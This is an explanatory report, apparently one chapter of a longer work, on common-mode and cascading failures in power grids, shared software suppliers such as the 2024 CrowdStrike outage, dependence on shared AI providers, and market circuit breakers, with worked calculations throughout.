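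The machines' resistance to changes in speed is called inertia. Engineers describe it with a number $H$, the seconds for which the energy of the spinning machines could supply their full rated power. If $\Delta P$ is the mismatch between supply and demand, $f_0$ the normal frequency and $S$ the machines' total rated power, frequency at first changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\Delta P \, f_0}{2\,H\,S}$$

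Suppose 1.5 GW of demand vanishes from a 30 GW, 50 Hz system with an $H$ of 3 seconds:

$$\frac{1.5 \times 50}{2 \times 3 \times 30} \approx 0.42 \text{ Hz per second}$$

The machines in this example hold 90 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and the surplus adds 1.5 gigawatt-seconds, or 1.7% of that, every second. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the speed rises by half that percentage, which is why the formula has a 2.

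Losing 1.5 GW of generation would make frequency fall at the same rate, reaching 48 Hz in about five seconds if nothing else responded. Power stations and batteries start to correct the mismatch within seconds, so the formula gives only the initial rate of change. The same loss on a grid twenty times as large would make frequency fall a twentieth as fast. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronic converters called inverters, which add no inertia unless engineers program them to imitate it.

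### Voltage and protective disconnection

Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. They do this mainly with reactive power, measured in megavars (MVAr), which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long power line always supplies some reactive power and absorbs more as it carries more power, so a lightly loaded line tends to push voltage up.

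Voltage or frequency too far from normal can destroy equipment, so relays disconnect, or "trip", generators, transformers and customers' machinery when a reading passes a set limit. Tripping protects the disconnected equipment but sometimes makes conditions worse for everything still connected.

Suppose three solar farms absorb reactive power in the same part of a 400 kV network, and their relays trip at 420, 425 and 430 kV. Losing any one of them raises the voltage by 6 kV. If the voltage drifts up to 421 kV, the first farm trips and the voltage rises to 427 kV. That trips the second farm, which raises the voltage to 433 kV and trips the third. If each loss raised the voltage by only 3 kV, the voltage would stop at 424 kV and the other two farms would stay on. A device that lowered the voltage by 5 kV would also keep those two farms on, but only if it acted before the second farm's relay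 did.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A much larger version of this cascade cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. This account draws on the panel's press briefing (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the full 472-page report.

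The trouble began about half an hour earlier with two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. The panel traced the first to a converter in southern Spain. The second was a familiar type, in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. This damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised voltages. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage dipped during the swings.

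By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and voltages were below 420 kV, the top of the normal European range. The grid collapsed within the next 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise as large renewable plants reduce their output, by about 500 MW in all |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
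| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and both grids go down |

Many of the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect in the first 48 seconds. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it produces, so cutting 500 MW of output removed roughly 100 MVAr of absorption just as the grid needed more. The plants that tripped near Granada had been absorbing another 165 MVAr, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

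The panel named no single root cause. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV at times, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left little or no margin. Some relays tripped below the required limits or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules expected, and faced no financial penalty. The event was partly a common-mode failure, because many plants had the same fixed power factor or overly sensitive protection, and the rising voltage then turned it into a cascade.

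According to the panel's simulations, more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. The simulations therefore give little support to the many commentators who blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia in a grid with so much solar power.

### What automation did in Iberia

Nearly everything that happened in the final half-minute was automatic, and the panel's root causes include no learned model. Relays and inverters followed fixed rules and settings, as did the emergency scheme that disconnects customers when frequency drops too low. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* describes this scheme starting as frequency fell towards 48 Hz. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting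 customers helps frequency recover, but it also reduces the load on lines, which can raise voltage further.

A lack of automation also contributed. Spanish operators switched shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The operators had no time to decide on and connect the rest. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel found manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts itself could have limited the voltage. The panel recommended automatic switching for the reactors and voltage-responsive control for generators.

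The blackout shows how little time people would have if a learned model set off a similar cascade. Operators had 19 seconds between the trip near Granada and the losses near Badajoz, and about five more before the connection to France began to break. But the blackout is not evidence about how learned models behave, and it is a poor argument against automation in general.

### Data centres that disconnect themselves

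In the United States, data centres that train and run AI models already affect grid stability, because they use a great deal of electricity and their protective equipment can cut that demand in an instant. No AI system was operating the grid in the events below.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Many line faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment reconnects a line after a moment. This fault did not clear, and repeated attempts to reconnect the line from both ends produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each time, voltage in the area dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards.

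About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid, although no utility had disconnected it. Many of the data centres had a rule that switched the site to its own backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and stayed off for hours. The reconnection equipment and the dip-counting rule were both conventional automation, and each was reasonable on its own. Grid operators had not expected so many customers to respond together.

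The loss was the same size as in the worked example, but the grid covering eastern North America is far larger than 30 GW. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which supply reactive power. The same loss could have caused much more trouble on a small island grid.

A bigger loss followed in the same region on 22 July 2026, when part of a 230 kV line came loose. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), by an engineer at the regional grid operator PJM, puts the loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest such load transfer PJM has seen. Demand in the area served by Dominion, the local utility, fell by about 22% within a minute. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes.

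This time, demand dropped in two waves. PJM and Dominion attribute the second, of about 1,100 MW, to the high voltage that the first had caused. If they are right, this was a short cascade, whereas in 2024 most sites responded separately to the same voltage dips. But their findings are preliminary, and Dominion's timeline puts the second wave ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line, so some sites may have been responding to the voltage dip from that attempt instead. Voltage readings from inside the data centres could settle the question. The answer affects the choice of remedy, because fewer reconnection attempts would reduce the dips but would not stop one group of data centres from raising the voltage and causing another group to drop off the grid.

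Grid planners normally look for problems like these by simulating faults. For this they need an engineering model of how each large customer responds, which is a set of equations and settings, not a machine-learning model. NERC surveyed grid companies after an alert in 2025 and found that such models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load would behave in a disturbance. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* gives the figures as about 25,500 of 33,300 MW.

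The 77% is the share of load whose behavior planners cannot predict, and much of it might ride through a fault without trouble. It is also spread across several separate grids, so one fault could not disconnect all of it. But it is about seventeen times the size of the 2024 loss, and planners cannot rule out a dangerous combination that they cannot simulate. Felter notes in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* that grid companies often have no direct contact with the owners of large loads and have few recordings of how those loads behave during disturbances.

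The figures also cover far more than AI. NERC's later alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), counts cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres as computational loads alongside AI training. A data centre running email servers with the same backup equipment would have disconnected from the grid in the same way.

### A wrong forecast on an unprecedented day

Grid operators use learned models, mostly for forecasting. They use the forecasts to decide which power stations to start, often a day ahead because some stations need hours to warm up. Suppose the model described earlier, whose training data included no day colder than −8°C, forecasts demand of 30 GW for a day at −20°C, but demand reaches 34 GW. If operators hold 2 GW in reserve (capacity that can start at short notice), they are still 2 GW short.

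Underestimating demand is serious, but the problem develops slowly by the standards of a grid. Operators would see demand rising above the forecast hours before the peak. They could import power, pay factories to stop work or, as a last resort, cut power to districts in turn. The greater danger is that the error uses up the grid's reserve capacity. If a power station failed that evening, a loss the grid would normally withstand, it could then start a cascade.

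There is evidence that forecasts fail in this way. When pandemic lockdowns began in 2020, models trained on earlier years overestimated demand in many places until forecasters adjusted them. Overestimates are the safer mistake because they leave too much generation available. Before the February 2021 freeze in Texas, planners had underestimated how high demand could go in extreme cold. During the freeze, operators cut off power to millions of customers to prevent a total collapse of the grid. The main cause was frozen power stations and gas equipment, and no investigation blamed a learned model.

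Reserves and frequent updates would normally contain a bad forecast. Imports are less dependable, because a cold spell often covers neighbouring regions too. If those regions rely on similar forecasting models, they may have no power to spare at the same hour.

### Batteries and chargers that follow one price

Electric cars, home batteries and heat pumps can help a grid by using power when it is plentiful, and sending them a price is a simple way to arrange this. But a sudden price change can make them all respond at once.

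Suppose 300,000 cars, each drawing 7 kW, start charging when the price drops at midnight. Together they add 2.1 GW of demand. If they all start in the same second on the 30 GW grid from the earlier example, frequency begins to fall by 0.58 Hz per second. If each charger waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by only about 3.5 MW per second, which ordinary power stations can follow easily. Britain requires a randomised delay in new home chargers for this reason.

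Learned controllers could make the problem harder to foresee. Thousands of copies trained to cut electricity bills may all learn to start charging in the same cheapest minute, though no programmer chose it. They could also make demand and prices swing repeatedly. Chargers would start when the price was low, the extra demand would raise the price, and the chargers would stop, causing the price to drop again. As with trading models, testing each controller separately would not reveal either problem.

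There is little evidence of this happening with learned models. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding by trading agents in a smart-grid scenario constructed to identify possible risks. Such a scenario can show how something might happen, but not how likely it is.

Real grids provide better evidence that synchronised responses can do harm, though from conventional systems. In Iberia, plants changed their output quickly in response to changes in market schedules. The panel found that where plants had no limit on how quickly they could change, the effect on voltage was sometimes comparable to switching a piece of equipment. Random delays and limits on the rate of change are good protections because they work whatever a controller has learned, as long as it cannot override them. Reserves then have to cover only what these protections don't prevent.

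### Bad sensor data

Control room operators monitor the grid through thousands of measurements, some of which are missing or wrong at any moment. Conventional software checks the measurements against the laws of physics. If 100 MW flows into a substation, 100 MW should flow out, apart from small losses. If the meters on the outgoing lines show 60 MW and 25 MW, the software flags a mismatch, and other readings usually help it find the faulty meter.

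The check can fail when several readings are wrong in a consistent way. If the incoming meter also shows 85, the readings add up and the missing 15 MW goes undetected. In 2009 the computer scientists Liu, Ning and Reiter showed, in simulations on standard test grids, that an attacker who knows a network's layout can choose false readings that pass such checks. Faults can also mislead automatic controls or leave operators uninformed without an attacker, as happened in two events that did not involve a learned model. In January 2019 the frequency of the continental European grid fell to about 49.8 Hz, partly because readings from lines between Germany and Austria had frozen and automatic control kept correcting for the old values. In the North American blackout of 2003, a failed alarm system left operators unaware of what was happening on their own lines.

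A learned model that takes in raw readings may skip the physical check, or fill in a missing value with something that looks normal. Filling in values this way is useful on most days, but during a disturbance, when normal values are least likely to be correct, it could hide the problem from the people who need to see it.

Accurate readings can also mislead if they are taken in the wrong place. Just before the trip near Granada, the voltage on the local 400 kV network was 417.9 kV, within the normal range. But relays often measure voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer, and Albustami and Taha note that control-room screens generally don't show that value. A model trained on control-room data would probably not have raised an alarm.

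Protective relays provide some defence against bad central data, because each one takes its own measurement and can disconnect an overloaded line without instruction from the control room. But a false reading in the control room can still lead operators or software to run the grid so close to its limits that many relays act together.

### Wrong advice under time pressure

The evidence for this danger in power grids so far consists of constructed cases, such as the tired operator and the unsafe switching step that Thapa and colleagues describe.

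An AI assistant could have done little in the final minute before the Iberian blackout, since nobody had time to read anything. In the half hour before that, operators were making choices about exports, lines and reactors. They followed an agreed procedure, which dealt with the oscillations they could see but used up voltage margin that was harder to see. An assistant trained on past responses would probably have recommended much the same. The operators would have had good reason to accept that advice, and its flaw would have been especially hard to catch because it solved the problem on their screens.

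Operators usually protect the grid by testing a switching step in a simulation before carrying it out. They aim to meet the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single line or power station. If an assistant suggested opening a line whose absence would overload another, the simulation would normally expose the mistake without relying on the assistant's reasoning.

Albustami and Taha point out, though, that standard tests usually check the grid after it has settled and leave out the relay settings inside power plants, so a plan could pass while the grid was one trip away from an overvoltage cascade. They built a test that calculates the voltage at each relay during the seconds after a fault. In simulations on four standard test grids and a 2,000-node model that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every initial event that led to a further trip within the period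 it covered. The test requires operators to know the relay settings or at least their limits. Because it uses physical equations rather than a learned model, it is a suitable independent check on a learned model's advice.

An independent check helps only if operators have time to run it and permission to refuse the assistant's advice. Under pressure, an operator may skip a two-minute simulation because the assistant has been right for months. Software that blocks a switching command until it passes the simulation protects better than an instruction to be careful, but operators need to be able to override the block in emergencies when waiting would be worse.

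### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In 2026 the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. This is Gartner's opinion, though headline writers have since repeated it almost as if it were a measured risk. No one can calculate a rate because there are no past cases, and Gartner has some commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on managing this kind of risk.

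Gartner's prediction has some basis. The Iberian blackout showed that ordinary faults can interact to cut power to a whole country in under two minutes, and a misconfigured model could cause one of those faults. But on the evidence so far, a learned model would cause such a blackout only if the grid was already short of reserves or voltage control, or had inaccurate settings. Operators can look for those weaknesses now, whether or not they expect Gartner to be right.

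## Checking for shared suppliers and shared updates

Services that seem unrelated can stop in the same minute because they share a cloud provider, AI model, security tool or update. These common-mode failures don't need a connection between services like the power lines that spread the grid failures above. The largest common-mode failure so far came on 19 July 2024, when a security update crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres around the world.

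### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error stops the whole computer rather than just one application. Two months after the outage, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers defended this design before Congress, saying that a security program needs kernel access to notice attackers who try to switch it off (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

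The company updated Falcon in two ways. It occasionally released a new version of the program, and 10 to 12 times a day it sent out small files describing attack patterns to look for. One of those files caused the outage.

The details come from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). In February 2024 the company added a feature that was supposed to compare 21 pieces of information with each pattern, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first few pattern files had a wildcard ("accept anything") in the 21st place, so the program never needed to look there. On 19 July a new file required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because the checker was also designed for 21 items.

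This was an ordinary software fault. Falcon does contain learned models, but the faulty file was separate from them, and Meyers testified that AI had not made the decision to release it. The learned models went through a more careful release process. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that they were part of the program, which the company released first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The pattern files skipped these stages because the company classed them as configuration data rather than code.

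That distinction made no difference to how much damage a bad file could do. Companies that use learned models can easily make the same mistake. A model's written instructions and reference documents are not code either, but changing them can alter its behaviour as much as a new version would.

CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers in one session at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The harm was great because many of the crashed computers belonged to organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest US companies. If it had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed.

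### Why recovery took days

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so an affected computer could crash at every restart before it downloaded the corrected file. Some people got the corrected file by restarting repeatedly, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* recommended using a network cable because it connects faster than Wi-Fi.

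Otherwise somebody had to start the machine in a special repair mode, find the file and delete it. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key, which the IT department might have stored on another crashed computer. If each repair takes 15 minutes, 50 technicians need 50 hours each to fix 10,000 machines. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and a week later about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

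Organisations hit by the same faulty CrowdStrike update recovered at very different speeds. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024), a briefing for Congress, notes that most airlines were back to normal after the weekend, while Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights and was still cancelling hundreds on the Monday.

The best measurements come from US hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans they had set up to detect ransomware attacks, and found disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could observe. They also monitored the connections through which other software reads patient records. An average of six of these failed each day in the two weeks before the update, and 128 failed on 19 July. More than half of the hospital services they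 timed recovered within six hours, but 8% took over two days. Scans from outside can't show whether patients came to harm or prove that CrowdStrike caused each failure, but the jump from 6 to 128 leaves little doubt that it caused most of them.

### The same average downtime with a different risk

Suppose ten hospitals in a region use AI software to read brain scans for signs of stroke, and each hospital's software is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The region can cope when the software is down at two hospitals at once, because ambulances take patients to the others. If it is down at three or more, some patients wait too long.

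If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. If every failure comes from a provider that all ten share, the chance is 1%. The table shows hours per year under these two arrangements and a third, in which five hospitals use one provider and the other five use a second that fails independently.

| Hours per year | Ten independent systems | One shared provider | Two providers, five hospitals each |
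|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime at each hospital | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| At least one hospital down | 838 | 88 | 174 |
| At least three down | 1 | 88 | 174 |
| All ten down | Practically none | 88 | 1 |

A manager at any one of these hospitals would see the same 88 hours in all three cases, and so could not detect the danger from the hospital's own records. The region would have trouble less often with a shared provider, which could make the arrangement look like an improvement until the first shared outage. Splitting the hospitals between two providers almost eliminates total failures but doubles the time in which at least half the hospitals are down. The split makes things worse in this region because it can't cope with three hospitals down at once.

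Real failures are a mixture. If each hospital is down for a fraction $p$ of the time, and a fraction $\beta$ of that downtime has a cause common to all $n$ hospitals, then

$$P(\text{all down}) \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^n$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is negligible and the first is 0.001, or about nine hours a year. Those nine hours would remain even if the region had twenty hospitals or every hospital fixed all its local faults. $\beta$ is hard to estimate because a region might have no shared failure for five years and then one that lasts three days.

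Downtime is also easier to notice than wrong output. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious within minutes, but if the shared model misreads images from a new type of scanner, ten hospitals could miss the same strokes while every system appears to work. A second opinion from a neighbouring hospital would repeat the error.

### The Financial Stability Board's three tests

Financial regulators have done the most detailed official work on finding such dependence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published it in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. A few companies dominate several of the layers, and some sell in more than one. A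 bank that buys applications from two vendors may therefore depend on one company for all the layers beneath them.

The FSB judges a dependence mainly by three tests, which suit hospitals just as well as banks.

| Test | Question | Evidence to collect | In the ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Would losing the service seriously harm essential operations? | A register of critical AI services and their providers | High for reading stroke scans, low for drafting letters |
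| Concentration | How many institutions rely on the same provider, or on closely connected ones? | The number of critical services behind each provider | Ten out of ten |
| Substitutability | How quickly, and at what cost, could users switch? | Estimates of switching time and cost, and the number of competitive rivals | Low if installing and testing another product takes six weeks |

The answers matter in combination. If ten hospitals use the same model to draft letters, concentration is high, but staff can type the letters themselves. For the stroke software, it is useful to compare how long a hospital would need to switch products with how long it can manage without one. The number of rival products is a poor guide to switching time, and if all ten hospitals tried to switch on the same night, a rival might not have enough computing capacity for them. The Financial Stability Board found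 little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth.

It also cites the Bank of England's 2024 survey, in which the three most common model providers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. These figures are based on mentions, so the supplier of an office chatbot counts as much as one whose model helps to run payments. Firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material. Concentration was therefore growing quickly in 2024, but mostly in uses where a failure would have been tolerable.

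Some evidence suggests that an outage at one AI provider can already show up in market data. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in a 2024 working paper that the FSB cites, found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This doesn't prove that the outages caused the changes, and the markets kept working. Still, many investors must have been using the same model for its outages to show up in the data.

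### Patching fast or testing first

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing pattern files in the same stages as new versions of the program, and customers can now delay or refuse them. Meyers told Congress that customers who wait will lack the latest information about threats.

Waiting to install updates became more dangerous in 2026 because AI tools began to find software flaws much faster. Observer's opinion article *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly release in November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one such failure would be 0.6% for a batch of 63 and about 12% for a batch of 1,235. The real increase in risk is smaller because no company runs every product in the batch, but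 the number of people who test the fixes has not grown twentyfold.

Operators can't simply take longer over a patch, because once it is published, attackers can compare the software before and after it, find the flaw it repairs, and attack anyone who has not installed it. Breeden gave this as a reason to patch quickly, but warned that patching can itself disrupt services. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how AI helped uncover flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and how the urgent updates that followed caused some limited outages. The causes of the larger outages that November are a separate question, and officials have found no sign of a link between them. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, says in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech*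 (2026) that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without the full cycle of tests.

An operator can roughly compare the risk of installing a patch at once with the risk of waiting. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a £1 million outage if a bank installs it immediately, and a 0.5% chance after a week of testing. Testing then saves £15,000 on average. If a successful attack through the flaw the patch fixes would cost £10 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack during that week is below 0.15%.

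A week's delay is probably acceptable for most flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted about 100,000 flaws published in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them. For those 1,363, a week's delay could be reckless. The sensible policy is therefore to patch a small number of flaws within hours and test the patches for the rest properly. The count leaves out undetected attacks, and attackers' tools are improving, so operators should recalculate often.

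The bank's calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If twenty banks install the same faulty patch on the same night, customers can't get round the problem by using a different bank. A regulator could ask banks to stagger their installations, but each would prefer to let another go first, and the last to install the patch would go longest without its protection. CrowdStrike's new system has a similar weakness because customers with important machines can choose to wait. If they all do, the early stages will contain only unimportant machines, and a fault that affects hospital servers may stay hidden until the update reaches hospitals. Suppliers need early testers whose systems resemble those of their most critical customers, and may have to pay for them.

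### Checks for operators and regulators

An operator can start by listing the services it could not go a day without. For each one, it should record the application, the model, the cloud provider, the security tool, and every company that can change the software without asking the operator first. Any name recorded for several services is a shared dependency. Suppliers also rely on other suppliers, so contracts should require them to disclose the model and cloud they use and to give notice before changing either. Blocking access to a provider for an hour in a planned drill will often reveal a dependency missing from the list.

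The row for the backup system deserves the most attention. A second data centre in another city offers no protection from a faulty update that reaches both centres within an hour. The operator can delay routine updates to the backup by a day or two, as long as it immediately patches flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Breeden has asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems on empty machines.

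Only a regulator can see that ten hospitals or twenty banks list the same provider. It can collect their lists and count how many critical services depend on each provider. Most financial authorities were far from doing this in 2025. In the FSB's survey of its members, fewer than half collected data on AI use every year. Those that did usually used questionnaires, which generally did not go to the AI providers. Health authorities had even less information, and Tully and colleagues knew of no US body that could monitor hospitals' systems nationally in close to real time. Their own scans used publicly visible signals, so a regulator could use the same method without asking hospitals for anything.

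### When diversity is only apparent

Two vendors may sell products under different names that send every question to the same model. Other vendors adapt a model obtained elsewhere and describe the result as their own. The Financial Stability Board found that some financial firms report such adapted models as third-party and others report them as internally developed, so a survey can count one model as several. Different models may also run in the same data centre or behind the same security tool.

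Flaws, like outages, can spread through these hidden links. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a vulnerability in one model can reach all the software built on it. Downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, removes the dependence on the provider's servers but not the shared vulnerability, because every copy has the same flaws.

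If vendors won't say what is inside their products, a buyer can test the products on the same difficult cases. Suppose two programs that read scans are each wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on the same scan 0.25% of the time. If both were wrong on 3% of scans, that would suggest a shared model or shared training data. It would not be proof, because a blurred scan is hard for any software. The buyer should also check whether the two programs give the same wrong answers on clear scans.

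Outage records can also hint at shared causes. When rare failures are independent, the variance of the daily count (the square of its standard deviation) is about equal to the average. The hospital connections that Tully and colleagues monitored had an average of 6 failures a day before the CrowdStrike update and a standard deviation of 3.7. That gives a variance of nearly 14, more than twice the average, so some of the failures were probably clustering even in ordinary weeks. Scheduled maintenance could explain that, and two weeks is a short record, but a regulator with years of data could investigate the clusters before a large one occurred.

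### The case against forced diversity

Several members of Congress worried about concentration after the outage. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called for "adequate vendor diversity". The second-best product may be considerably worse, though. Suppose a regulator makes five of the ten hospitals move from a provider that is down 1% of the time to one that is down 3% of the time. All ten hospitals are then down together for fewer than three hours a year, instead of 88. But average downtime per hospital doubles to 175 hours, and the time with at least five hospitals down rises from 88 hours to almost 350.

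Running two products can also weaken security, because the organisation has two sets of accounts, connections and patches to look after, and an attacker may need a weakness in only one of them. The FSB warns that using too many providers can make a firm's systems hard to manage, and says that large providers can improve resilience because they have more resources. CrowdStrike told Congress that data from each customer helps to protect the others. The company has an interest in saying so, but a security firm that sees more attacks probably recognises new ones sooner.

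Changing vendors may also leave the underlying weakness in place. In 2007 a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, crashed its customers' computers. According to Eric Swalwell, a member of the same committee, Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages, adding an automatic way to undo them and moving code out of the kernel. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike was still sending its pattern files to all its customers at once. Requiring all such suppliers to release updates in stages would have limited the 2024 outage more than requiring hospitals to buy from several of them, and would have cost hospitals much less.

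Requiring operators to use different suppliers makes most sense where a total failure would be far worse than several partial ones and the services still running can take over the work. Emergency call centres are a good candidate because a centre with spare staff can answer calls from the next county, but stroke units are a poor one because patients may not survive the longer journey to another hospital.

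## Halting the system and running without it

Spare capacity and a second supplier can limit how far a failure spreads, but something still has to stop it. Relays on a power grid act within a second or so, and automatic rules at financial exchanges take a few seconds. Over the next few minutes, people decide whether to switch off a particular program. They may then have to run the service without it for hours.

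| Stop | Trigger | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its previous close | Exchanges, automatically | Nobody can sell shares to raise cash |
| Limit on a single share | Price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds | The exchange that lists the share, automatically | Funds that hold the share become hard to value |
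| A firm's kill switch | A limit on losses or orders, or a manager's judgement | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Trades left half finished |
| Load shedding | Frequency drops below a set value, such as 49 Hz | Relays automatically, or the control room | Some customers lose power |
| Return to earlier software | Errors increase after an update | Whoever controls the updates | Old faults come back |

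Engineers and regulators designed these stops for conventional systems. Nobody has shown that a learned model caused any of the market halts or power cuts described below.

### Market-wide circuit breakers

In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall does so again. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 pm. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

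The market-wide circuit breaker triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, describes these events in detail.

| Date | 7% threshold crossed | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
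| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time. The futures exchange CME did not receive the data feed that carries the halt message, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. That is a small number, but trading programs can do a lot in a minute, and an automatic halt is not complete until every manual step is done.

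The index fell further after every halt, but the halts may have made the fall more orderly. The Working Group found that prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But the group's members run or trade on the exchanges concerned, and they had no equally bad days without halts for comparison.

Other studies are also fairly reassuring. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after reopening, but so did purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reported in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that market conditions generally improved after the halts, though firms that supply liquidity were more reluctant to return than after a halt in a single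 share. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts and suspects it would have coped without them (Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). The halts probably did little harm, but it is hard to show that they were needed.

### Single-share limits on 24 August 2015

After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges began to limit sudden moves in individual shares. The rule sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes. In 2015 the band for large companies was 5% either way for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes of trading.

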